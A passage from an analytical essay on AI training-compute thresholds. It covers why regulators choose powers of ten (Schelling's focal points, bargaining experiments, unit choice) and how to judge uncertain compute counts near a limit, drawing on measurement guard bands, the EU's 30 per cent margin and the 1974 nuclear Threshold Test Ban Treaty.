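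The Commission said it later raised the figure because it had removed unrepresentative research models. Judging by the descriptions, it dropped the two smallest models, kept the other two and added six. Dropping the two smallest alone raises the geometric mean to 9.5×10^22, so the stated reason is enough to justify a figure close to 10^23.

The July list is below. The Commission refers to the models only by letter. The last column shows each model's compute, recalculated as C ≈ 6 × N × D with the same training data but exactly one billion parameters.

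| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | Above 2×10^23? | Recalculated for one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 7.5×10^22 | No | No | 2.0×10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 10^23 | On the line | No | Unchanged |
| C | 0.6 billion | 1.3×10^23 | Yes | No | 2.2×10^23 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 1.5×10^23 | Yes | No | 6.0×10^22 |
| D | 1.5 billion | 1.6×10^23 | Yes | No | 1.1×10^23 |
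| F | 2.5 billion | 1.8×10^23 | Yes | No | 7.2×10^22 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 3.7×10^23 | Yes | Yes | 2.2×10^23 |
| H | 1 billion | 6.5×10^23 | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |

The median of the published figures is 1.55×10^23 and the geometric mean is about 1.8×10^23. Both become 2×10^23 when rounded to one digit, and 10^23 when only the power of ten is kept. Six of the eight models exceed 10^23 and a seventh is right at that value, but only two exceed 2×10^23. A threshold of 10^23 would include models C and G, which a threshold at the median would exclude, and would leave model B in doubt.

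Whether Model B exceeds the threshold depends on rounding and on a guess about utilisation. The Commission gives the model's compute as 10^23, which is not "greater than" the threshold, but the figures in its calculation multiply to 1.08×10^23. The Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation in that calculation, in July. In April the AI Office had assumed 56 per cent for what appears to be the same model, and had reached 1.2×10^23.

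Rounding down has a legal justification. Seven of the eight models have at least a billion parameters, and the recital suggests that such models should count as general-purpose if their training data was large. A threshold of 2×10^23 would leave out five of the seven, while 10^23 leaves out only model A and perhaps model B. However, 7×10^22 would have included all seven. The Commission defended 10^23 only as a typical figure, not as a way to include more models.

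Rounding to powers of ten also exaggerated the change in evidence between the two lists. Between April and July, the median on a logarithmic scale rose fourfold and the geometric mean between six- and sevenfold, but the threshold rose tenfold. A smaller revision of the examples might have left the threshold unchanged. Rounded to one digit, the geometric mean would have risen from 3×10^22 to 2×10^23, which is closer to the change in the data.

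The evidence could support one significant digit, but hardly two. The eight published figures typically differ from their geometric mean by about a factor of two, and the Commission selected the models instead of drawing them at random. Six of the models have a size other than one billion parameters. Adjusting the figures to that size puts both the median and the geometric mean between 1.0 and 1.2×10^23, so rounding to 10^23 changes very little. The guidelines don't mention this adjustment, but it shows that 10^23 is a better estimate of what the Commission wanted to measure than the published averages suggest.

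## Do powers of ten help parties agree on a limit?

The European Commission could choose 10^23 without another party's consent, but a treaty limit works only if several governments accept the same number. Each government may care more about reaching an agreement than about the exact number. A power of ten might then help because each government expects the others to settle on it, a reason that doesn't apply to an official working alone.

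The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked how people reach agreement when many outcomes would be better for all of them than no agreement, but their interests don't single one out.

### Schelling's coordination games

Suppose two players each write down a number without consulting each other. If the numbers match, both win the same prize; otherwise neither wins anything. Any number works equally well if both players write it, so the payoffs don't help them choose. Each player has to guess what the other will guess, knowing that the other is doing the same. A focal point is an option that ends this regress because it stands out and each player expects the other to see that it does.

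Schelling tried problems of this kind on a few dozen people. When he asked them to call heads or tails, 36 said heads and six said tails. In another problem, two players divided $100 by each writing down a claim, and neither got anything if the claims totaled more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

One of his problems is close to the choice of a compute threshold. He asked 41 people to name an amount of money, which they would receive if they all named the same amount. Thirty-eight named a power of ten, but they disagreed on which one. Twelve chose $1,000,000, and the other 26 chose other powers. The chance that two people picked at random from the 41 had both chosen $1,000,000 was 8 per cent.

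People trying to agree on a number don't always choose the roundest one. When Schelling asked people to try to circle the same number as each other from a list of six, slightly more of them circled 7, the first on the list, than 100.

Schelling thought that a focal point had to be unique as well as conspicuous. He gave some people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to choose a meeting place. The 11 who chose the house all met, while the other four each chose a different crossroads. Powers of ten are more like the crossroads, because there are many of them, unless something else has already narrowed the choice to one.

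### Round numbers as places to stop

Schelling argued that focal points matter even when negotiators can talk and don't have to guess. Each side would usually rather concede a little more than lose the agreement, and each suspects this of the other. The talks can end only at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat, and people find it hard to stand firm at a position that differs only slightly from those on either side of it. They can defend a focal point, even an arbitrary one, by asking "If not here, where?" A party that has demanded 60 per cent, for example, can fall back to 50 and hold there, but if it falls back to 49, the other side will expect it to keep conceding.

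A government that proposes a limit of 1.3×10^25 FLOP will find it hard to resist small increases. If its rival asks for 1.4×10^25, the difference is hard to fight over, because leading developers cover it in about 17 days when their training compute grows fivefold a year. The same argument applies to each further increase of 0.1×10^25, and ten such increases raise the limit to 2.3×10^25. A government that proposes 10^25 can answer that the next number with an equal claim is 10^26, which is ten times higher. Both sides then have a reason not to ask for small increases, since these look like first steps towards a much higher limit.

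Schelling gives examples from real bargaining. A car salesman who names a lowest price of $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to knock off the $7.63. The governments that funded the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration in the 1940s considered many formulas for sharing the cost and settled on 1 per cent of each country's gross national product. The United States also preferred that formula, so we can't tell from this example how much of the result came from roundness and how much from American influence.

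The wide gap between powers of ten can also make agreement harder. If one government insists on 10^25 and another on 10^26, there is no power of ten between them. Schelling observed that negotiators often end by splitting the difference, which here would give 5.5×10^25 on an ordinary scale or 3.2×10^25 on a logarithmic one. His theory therefore favours a power of ten when the parties already want roughly the same limit, but it might favour 3×10^25 when they insist on neighbouring powers of ten.

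### Limits in war

Schelling was mainly interested in how enemies keep a war limited without negotiating. Neither side used poison gas in the fighting of the Second World War, which he describes as a largely tacit agreement. "No gas" was a rule that needed no explanation. The two sides could have observed another rule, such as gas only against soldiers or only in defence, but each would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind. In Korea, the armies found stopping places at the 38th parallel and at a river on the northern border, and the United States distinguished atomic weapons from all others.

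He doubted that a limit on the size of atomic weapons could have held in the same way. Weapons come in a continuous range of sizes, so it is hard to justify any particular maximum over a slightly larger one. Only a maximum of zero is obvious to everyone. He concluded that limits of this kind have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous".

Training compute is as continuous as explosive yield, so this part of the theory counts against any number of FLOP, round or not, as a focal point. A ban on all training would be easier to recognise, and so would a ban on anything larger than the largest existing model. But Schelling wrote that even a parallel of latitude can work when no more natural line is available. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is much like the 38th parallel, which is a whole number of degrees on a continuous scale and follows no feature on the ground.

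Another weakness of the comparison with war is that armies that can't communicate need a limit both can recognise without talking, whereas governments drafting a treaty can write 1.3×10^25 into the text. Once they sign, that number is as definite as 10^25. Governments could still haggle endlessly before they sign and whenever they reopen the text.

### What the experiments found

Later researchers repeated Schelling's informal tests with real prizes. In *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), players saw circles and squares on a grid and tried to assign each circle to the same square as their partner did. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews this experiment and later ones, and concludes that people find focal points easily when their interests coincide.

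Mehta, Starmer and Sugden had also studied players whose interests conflict. In their 1992 experiment, two players each received four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10. The players wrote down demands without consulting each other and got nothing if their demands totalled more than £10. When each player held two aces, 95 per cent demanded £5.

Uneven hands created two focal points, an equal split and a split in proportion to the aces. Among players with three aces, 52 per cent demanded £5 and 12 per cent demanded the proportional £7.50. Another 24 per cent demanded £6, which Isoni and colleagues describe as the closest round number between the two. Demanding £6 was risky because 48 per cent of players with one ace demanded £5, and both players got nothing when those two demands were paired.

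Even a tiny conflict can weaken a focal point. In Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), two players chose between options labelled X and Y and earned money only if they chose the same one. When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X. Two players picked at random would then match 64 per cent of the time, because

0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64

The researchers next changed the payments so that one option paid the first player $5.10 and the second $5, and the other option did the reverse. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. Players who would earn more from X were less likely to choose it than their partners were, as if each side were giving way to the other. When the larger payment was $6 or $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more, and the rate was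 46 or 47 per cent.

Results were better when the game looked like bargaining. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) showed two players a grid with a base for each player and some discs worth money. Each player claimed discs without knowing the other's claims, and if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some layouts, each base had one disc near it, which suggested an obvious division. In others, each disc was equally far from both bases. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to earn in the games with two discs.

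| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | No such cue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The cue still helped when one player stood to get £1 more than the other, but its effect nearly vanished when the gap was £9. In a later experiment, both possible agreements favoured the same player, so the payments were unequal but the players had no conflict over which agreement to choose. They agreed more often than when each preferred a different outcome, so conflicting preferences reduced agreement more than unequal payments did.

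Governments may not know exactly how much a given limit would hurt their rivals, and the experiments suggest that this could make a focal point harder to accept. When players knew only their own values for the discs, they followed the cue less often than when they knew everything. Deciding in groups, as negotiating teams do, may help a little. Pairs who decided together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference in payments was small.

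Open negotiation further reduced the role of such cues. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) gave players 90 seconds to see and respond to each other's claims. Players mostly avoided leaving money unclaimed, then kept the division as equal as possible. The position of the discs mattered only when several divisions met both tests, and then it influenced who got the larger share.

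However, people often claim less than they could. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), a clash over one disc no longer cancelled a player's other claims, so claiming every disc could never earn a player less than claiming only some. Yet in 20 of the 24 games, at most half the players claimed every disc. Most of the other claims fitted a division that used all the money and split it as evenly as possible. Many players seem to have asked what would work for both sides, which is how Schelling thought people find focal points.

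A dispute over AI limits could resemble any row of the table. If two governments both want a limit near 10^25 but differ over the first digit, their dispute is close to the £6 and £5 game, and a round number might well settle it. If one wants 10^24 and the other has companies that already train above 10^26, the conflict is much larger than any that a conspicuous number resolved in these experiments. The experiments involved small sums and short games, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a treaty.

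### The AI thresholds as a test

Nearly all the drafters of the AI laws and proposals chose a power of ten, but they chose six different ones, from 10^22 to 10^27. Answers to Schelling's money problem followed the same pattern.

Among powers of ten, the more prominent ones don't seem to have been chosen more often. In English, 10^24 is a septillion and 10^27 an octillion, and both have their own metric prefixes (yotta and ronna). They should stand out more than 10^25 and 10^26, which have neither their own name nor their own prefix. Yet together they account for three of the 14 round totals, while 10^25 alone accounts for four.

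Proposed limits on the speed of computing facilities are also powers of ten. Koopmanschap and Barten list the proposal by Miotti and colleagues as requiring a licence from 10^17 operations a second and banning speeds above 10^19, and Aguirre's as requiring a licence from 10^18 and banning speeds above 10^20. In each proposal, the ban again starts at 100 times the level for a licence. But the two proposals set their speed limits ten times apart, even though their limits on total compute are identical. At the highest permitted speed, a developer would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days under Aguirre's rules and in just over three years under Miotti's.

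The European and American thresholds are the clearest evidence against strong coordination. The American executive order set its threshold at 10^26, and only two months later European negotiators settled on 10^25, even though the American number was round and well publicised. The different thresholds are consistent with Schelling's theory, which applies only to parties that need to agree, because neither side lost much by having its own. But they do rule out the idea that one power of ten was so prominent that everyone would converge on it.

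US policymakers have repeatedly used the same number. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that 10^26 FLOP "has emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny". He named the EU's AI Act among the laws that use compute thresholds, although the Act's threshold is ten times lower. California kept 10^26 in SB 53 a year later, when the executive order was no longer in force.

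Copying explains this without any bargaining, since a legislator who borrows a familiar figure has less to justify. But Schelling thought that precedent can create focal points, and that its influence in negotiations far exceeds its logical or legal force. A Californian senator would have produced the same bill whether they kept 10^26 to save effort or because every lobbyist expected it.

### Changing the unit

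Negotiators who worked in a different unit would choose a different round limit. For example, 10^26 FLOP is about 1.16 million petaflop/s-days, so negotiators using that unit would probably have written one million, which is 14 per cent lower. The table converts 10^26 FLOP into three units and rounds each result to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale.

| Unit | 10^26 FLOP in that unit | Nearest power of ten | Equivalent in FLOP |
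|---|---|---|---|
| A multiplication and an addition counted as one operation | 5×10^25 | 10^26 | 2×10^26 |
| Petaflop/s-days | 1.16 million | 1 million | 8.6×10^25 |
| Hours of one H100 chip at full 16-bit speed | 28 million | 10 million | 3.6×10^25 |

The round limits in the last column differ by a factor of more than five, although the physical quantity behind them is the same. One of the treaty proposals has already used a different unit, the number of chips. Scher and colleagues would monitor computing facilities with 16 or more H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That is about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, which looks oddly exact in scientific notation, but an engineer would recognise it as two servers, because Nvidia sells these chips in servers of eight.

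Schelling's theory can accommodate this, because he wrote that the prominence of a focal point depends on "time and place and who the people are". Nearly everyone who now negotiates over training compute uses FLOP, so they see 10^26 as a rounder number than 8.6×10^25.

The choice of unit still matters, because whoever frames the problem has some influence over the answer. Schelling showed this by asking two players to divide a $25 tax without communicating. When he told them that their incomes were $100 and $150, most chose shares of $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split. A government that wanted a lower limit could similarly push for talks to use chip-hours. Its rivals could easily convert the units and notice, so the advantage would probably be small.

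### What each explanation predicts

The table compares focal-point bargaining with four other explanations for the powers of ten. The five make different predictions about intermediate values, repetition and later changes.

| Explanation | Values such as 2×10^25 or 3×10^25 | Repeated values | Small amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to match knowledge | Appear when the evidence is good enough | Where drafters have similar evidence | More common as evidence improves |
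| Round numbers come to mind first | 2 and 5 common, 3 rare | Fairly common, since there are few options | Possible, for instance from 1 to 2 |
| Notation and charts | Rare in scientific notation | Fairly common, since there are very few options | Rare; changes tend to be tenfold |
| Copying | As common as in the texts copied | Very common among related texts | Rare |
| Focal-point bargaining | Rare, unless the parties are stuck between two powers | Common among parties that need to agree | Strongly resisted |

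The lack of totals starting with a 2 or a 5 counts against the idea that drafters use whatever round numbers come to mind. The idea that they round to match the precision of their knowledge fits better, but it doesn't explain why the Commission wrote 10^23 when the averages of its published figures pointed to 2×10^23.

Notation is the explanation that best fits this part of the record. Of the limits written in scientific notation, 14 of the 15 totals and all four speed limits are powers of ten. The same laws and proposals include limits written in ordinary numbers, such as 10,000 business users, a billion parameters, 16 chips, company revenues of $500 million and SB 1047's cost test of $100 million. Only three of those five are powers of ten. A lower share is what we would expect if notation mattered, but five examples are too few to rule out chance.

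Repeated values are consistent with copying, particularly in the United States, where drafters of the later texts plainly had the earlier ones to draw on. But copying can't explain the first number in a series, and drafters could have copied 2×10^26 just as easily, so there must be another reason the original number was round.

Limits that several parties had to accept are no rounder in this record than limits that one drafter or agency could set alone, so bargaining has left no distinctive trace. Of the four fixed totals that legislatures adopted or passed, in the AI Act and the two Californian bills, three are powers of ten. The other 11, from the executive order, the Commission's guidelines and the treaty proposals, are all powers of ten. Focal points may still have played a part, because treaty drafters may have been anticipating what governments would later accept, and officials within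 an administration bargain too. But drafters choose powers of ten even where no outside party has to agree.

There is little evidence about amendments. Legislators left the European threshold unchanged in July 2026 despite pressure to raise it. This could reflect the resistance Schelling described, but ordinary inertia explains it equally well, since they left the surrounding articles unchanged too. The one completed change was a tenfold increase in the Commission's guidelines, from 10^22 to 10^23. Notation, focal points and rounding can each explain a step of that size.

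The most useful missing evidence is the sequence of offers in a real negotiation. If European negotiators considered 2×10^25 and dropped it because nobody could say why it shouldn't be 3×10^25, focal points mattered. If they only proposed powers of ten, they had already narrowed the options through notation or habit before the bargaining began. A future revision of the limit could also help distinguish the explanations. An increase from 10^25 to 10^26 would be compatible with every explanation in the table except a strict form of copying. A compromise at 3×10^25 between governments that wanted 10^25 and 10^26 would be hard to explain by notation and would look very much like splitting the difference.

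## How should a count close to the limit be judged?

Once a law or treaty sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP, someone has to decide how to treat a model whose estimated training compute is 9.8×10^24 or 1.1×10^25. Officials in many other fields face the same problem, because they have to compare inexact measurements with exact legal limits. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known to specialists as JCGM 106, is the international guide to such decisions. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) is one of the eight bodies behind it.

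The guide uses two limits. The tolerance limit applies to the true value, which nobody can observe. The acceptance limit applies to the measured value, and inspectors use it to decide when to act. The gap between the two limits is the guard band. A legislature can therefore set the tolerance limit by policy and leave inspectors to choose an acceptance limit that suits their instruments.

### Acting at, below or above the limit

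The most basic rule is simple acceptance, under which an inspector accepts every measured value within the legal limit and rejects the rest. Both sides share the consequences of mistakes, and they usually agree beforehand on how uncertain the measurement may be. If a reading falls almost exactly on the limit, the decision has up to a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.

Under guarded acceptance, the inspector acts before the reading reaches the legal limit. A common guard band is two standard deviations wide, which keeps the chance that a cleared item breaks the limit to 2.3 per cent or less. Under guarded rejection, the inspector acts only when the reading exceeds the limit by a set margin, which suits authorities that want clear evidence before they punish anyone. In one of the guide's examples, the speed limit is 100 kilometres an hour and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of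 2 per cent. Officers who want to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of 107 or above. In another, the limit for the steroid nandrolone in farm animals is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory that wants to be 95 per cent sure that a sample exceeds it treats readings of 2.37 or above as suspect.

The same rules work for training compute if errors are treated as factors. The table uses the earlier 90 per cent error bands, which are a factor of 1.3 for developers' counts and a factor of 3 for outsiders' estimates.

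| Rule for a limit of 10^25 FLOP | Act on a developer's count above | Act on an outsider's estimate above |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance (95% sure that a cleared model is within the limit) | 7.7×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Simple acceptance | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Guarded rejection (95% sure that an accused model is over it) | 1.3×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| Guarded rejection (99.9% sure) | 1.6×10^25 | 7.9×10^25 |

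A regulator that had only outsiders' estimates, and wanted as much certainty as the traffic police, could not accuse a developer of exceeding the limit if its estimated compute was below 7.9×10^25 FLOP. If the limit were 2×10^25 FLOP, every figure in the table would double, so guard bands work as well around any other number as around a power of ten.

A guard band makes one kind of mistake less likely and the other more likely. Suppose a model truly used 9×10^24 FLOP, which is within the limit. Simple acceptance, applied to the developer's count, would wrongly flag it about 25 per cent of the time, and guarded acceptance 84 per cent. For a model that truly used 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit, guarded acceptance reduces the chance of wrongly clearing it from about 28 per cent to 1 per cent. Only a better measurement reduces both risks. OIML's guide treats the trade-off between them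 as a business or policy decision, because it depends on which mistake does more harm.

### The EU's 30 per cent margin

The European Commission's guidelines require a provider's estimate to be accurate, in its own best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a provider reports 8×10^24 FLOP, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 5.6×10^24 to 1.04×10^25, and the top of that range is over the 10^25 threshold. Any reported figure between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25 leaves it uncertain whether the model crossed the threshold.

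The margin is lopsided because it is a percentage of the reported figure, not the true one. If a model used 10^25 FLOP, its provider could report up to 23 per cent too little or 43 per cent too much and stay within the margin. The provider could therefore record a model that actually used 1.3×10^25 FLOP as having used 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold.

For reports in the doubtful range, the guidelines amount to simple acceptance. A provider whose estimate meets the threshold must notify the Commission, and one whose estimate falls short must keep monitoring its compute. The margin limits how uncertain the estimate may be, but it doesn't move the threshold. Providers can't wait until their estimate reaches 1.3×10^25 to notify, and a provider with an estimate of 8×10^24 doesn't have to notify merely because the true value might be higher.

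The Commission did not attach a probability to the margin. A range that contains the true value 95 per cent of the time is about twice as wide as one that contains it 68 per cent of the time, so "within 30 per cent" could describe estimates of different quality. The choice of counting method can matter too. If one method gives 9.6×10^24 and another gives 1.04×10^25, the results are well within 30 per cent of each other, but only the second triggers a notification. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, which would help an official judge whether the choice was reasonable.

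It is also unclear what happens if a provider honestly estimates its compute at 9.5×10^24 but the true figure is 1.05×10^25. The provider's duties apply from the moment its model meets the condition, whether or not it has notified anyone. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the guidelines don't treat an error within the margin as a defence. If the provider challenges the presumption of systemic risk, the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, but the provider has to supply the evidence and its duties continue in the meantime.

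The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* allows a different kind of tolerance, 5 per cent for deliberate approximations, such as leaving out the small networks that route tokens in a mixture-of-experts model. Developers know that each of these omissions makes the total too low. Under the international guide, people first correct a measurement for every significant error they know of, and the uncertainty covers only what remains. Ignoring attention lowers the count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by nearly 7 per cent, which would exceed the Forum's tolerance but fall well within the Commission's 30 per cent margin. On the guide's principle, a developer who knows of such an omission should add the missing compute back, even though the margin would cover it.

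The Forum would also let companies start with a rough estimate from chip-days and count precisely only where the estimate warrants it. For the EU threshold, a model near 10^23 FLOP would need no careful count, while one near 9×10^24 would.

### When a provider must give notice

Under the guidelines, a provider must estimate the total training compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The notification must describe how the provider reached the figure, including any approximations.

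Early notice matters because a large cluster can pass a limit quickly. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second add 1.2×10^25 FLOP in two weeks. If their owner gave notice two weeks after a model's training compute crossed 10^25 FLOP, the total could already have reached 2.2×10^25 FLOP.

But early estimates can be wrong because plans change. Suppose a company plans to use 9×10^24 FLOP and decides halfway through to add 1.5×10^24 of reinforcement learning. The two weeks run from when it becomes known that the model will meet the threshold, so they presumably start when the company makes that decision rather than when the running total passes 10^25. The provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model, even after release, so a model that was below the threshold at launch can cross it through updates.

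Erben and colleagues proposed almost the same timing, with notification when a company commits the resources for pre-training, and wanted regulators to clarify what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission uses the phrase "reasonably likely", which sounds less demanding but has no probability attached either. Under the table's assumptions about a developer's count, a forecast of 10^25 FLOP means an even chance of crossing, and a forecast of 1.3×10^25 means a 95 per cent chance. The AI Office encourages providers to talk to it informally during training, so a company with a forecast of 9.5×10^24 can ask whether to notify.

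### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The closest precedent for a treaty limit on training compute is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, but both countries announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit.

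van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* how the Americans arrived at the number. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150, because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least that much. The United States could measure Soviet tests only to within a factor of two, yet its officials argued over three numbers that together spanned a factor of two. They also moved from a power of ten to a number that wasn't one. Van der Vink and Paine think they most likely chose 150 because it interfered least with American weapons development.

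Both countries planned to check the limit with seismometers. Seismologists measure the strength of the waves from an explosion and convert it into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

M = A + B × log q + site correction

where M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants. The United States had fitted its formula to its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the cold, stable rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet test looked larger than a Nevada test with the same yield. An American test in Alaska in 1965 had shown how large such an effect could be. Its yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

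An uncertainty of "a factor of two" meant that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Officials had originally used the phrase for a 90 per cent range, a less demanding standard, so it was once as ambiguous as the EU's 30 per cent.

### How measurement error became an accusation

In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. The next year, its scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

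The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sided with the accusers. It cited Soviet tests with central estimates well above 150 kilotons and claimed that the Soviets had nearly doubled their yields within a year of the United States halving its estimates.

Congress's technical advisers reached a different conclusion in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). According to its *Executive Summary*, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. All the estimates were consistent with true yields of 150 kilotons or less, since about half of any tests held exactly at the limit will measure slightly above it. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, had likewise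 attributed incorrect claims of Soviet cheating to the neglect of geology.

Under the measurement guide, one first finds the best estimate and then chooses a decision rule. The Air Force panel instead built its caution, in the guide's terms a guard band, into the estimate itself, so officials could mistake a deliberately high figure for a neutral measurement.

Some officials also treated the factor of two as the amount by which a country could cheat undetected. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a country planning a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of a reading at or below 150. A 200-kiloton test would have had about a 21 per cent chance of such a reading, but the chance that five such tests would all appear to comply was about one in 2,500. Van der Vink and Paine, who are openly critical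 of the Reagan and Bush administrations, argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on testing.

### Tolerated breaches and on-site measurement

The negotiators had allowed for honest mistakes, because a weapon's designers can't predict its yield exactly. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the two governments' understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

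In 1990, a new protocol provided for hydrodynamic measurement at the test site, as well as seismic monitoring, for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. Inspectors could attend tests planned above 35 kilotons, less than a quarter of the limit. In CORRTEX, the American version of the hydrodynamic method, engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the device. The shock wave crushes the cable, and they estimate the yield from how fast it shortens.

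The US government put CORRTEX's uncertainty at a factor of 1.3. The *Executive Summary* of the 1988 report concluded that seismology could do equally well. Newer methods would reduce its uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.5, and test explosions of known yield at the Soviet site would reduce it to about 1.3. A joint US-Soviet experiment that year supported this conclusion. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the explosion on the Soviet side, very close to the on-site measurements.

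Even an instrument beside the explosion could not settle every case. In the American half of the experiment, CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons for a test that US officials insisted was within the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported a Soviet seismic reading of 140 kilotons.

### What carries over to training compute

The treaty's history suggests that a shared bias can do more damage than random scatter. A regulator that estimated a secretive developer's compute from the typical efficiency of other companies would risk repeating the mistake of judging Soviet tests by data from Nevada. Known totals for a few of the developer's own training runs would help calibrate the estimate, much as explosions of known yield help seismologists.

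Combining methods also reduces random error. If n independent methods are each accurate to within a factor K, the combined estimate is accurate to within

K^(1/√n)

so three methods with a factor of 2 give a factor of about 1.5 together. But this doesn't remove an error that the methods share, and the hardware and architecture methods of counting compute often rely on the same token counts.

The comparison fails most clearly over definitions. Both governments accepted what yield meant, and under the 1990 protocol, several explosions even counted as one test only if they occurred within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second. Training compute has no agreed definition. OIML's guide applies only to a quantity with "an essentially unique true value", and training compute has one only after the parties agree on what to include. A guard band can't resolve questions of inclusion,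 such as whether synthetic data counts.

Training is also easier to control than an explosion, because a developer can watch the total grow and stop before the limit. A compute treaty would therefore have less need to excuse accidental breaches, but it would be harder to police from abroad. Seismic stations throughout the world detect a 150-kiloton explosion, while a training run sends out no comparable signal. A country that cheats in a series of nuclear tests will also probably produce a suspicious reading at some point, whereas a developer that wants one forbidden model has to escape detection only once.

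### Why a reporting duty can tolerate more error than a ban

The best guard band depends on what happens to a model that appears to be over the limit. Acting against it makes sense, on average, if

P(over the limit) > A ÷ (A + B)

where A is the cost of acting against a model that was within the limit and B is the cost of overlooking one that was over it. Suppose that overlooking a model costs nine times as much as an unnecessary report. A developer should then report if the chance of being over is more than 10 per cent, which on the earlier assumptions means from a count of about 8.2×10^24 FLOP. If the costs were the other way round, a regulator should wait for 90 per cent, or about 1.2×10^25.

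An unnecessary report means some extra paperwork for a company, and the regulator can disregard it. The AI Act's extra duties are a heavier burden, but the Commission can lift them. Mistakes under a ban are harder to reverse. Stopping a lawful run can waste a large investment, and a model that inspectors wrongly let through may be copied before anyone notices the error.

Supporters of a ban could reply that one forbidden model might cause a catastrophe, so even a 1 per cent chance of crossing the limit is too high. This would require a wide guard band. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer would have to stop at a count of about 6.9×10^24, and inspectors who had only outsiders' estimates would have to stop any training run above about 2.1×10^24.

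Governments would still want stronger evidence before imposing penalties, so a treaty could use guarded acceptance to decide when to stop a run and guarded rejection to decide when to punish its developer. The nuclear treaty eventually had a similar structure, with inspections starting at 35 kilotons and an allowance for slight breaches of the 150-kiloton limit.

### Who checks the count in 2026

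These rules depend on someone other than the developer being able to check the count. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. In August, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from providers, which lets it examine their records but not measure the computation itself.

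The most readily available outside evidence is cloud companies' billing records, which list the chips a developer rented and for how many hours. These records can sometimes settle a case without an assumption about utilisation. An H100 running at full 16-bit speed would need about 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, so a 16-bit run that used fewer H100-hours can't have crossed the EU threshold. But one cloud company's records don't cover chips that a developer owns or rents elsewhere. H100s also contain counters that track operations, but they are for debugging and offer little protection against tampering.

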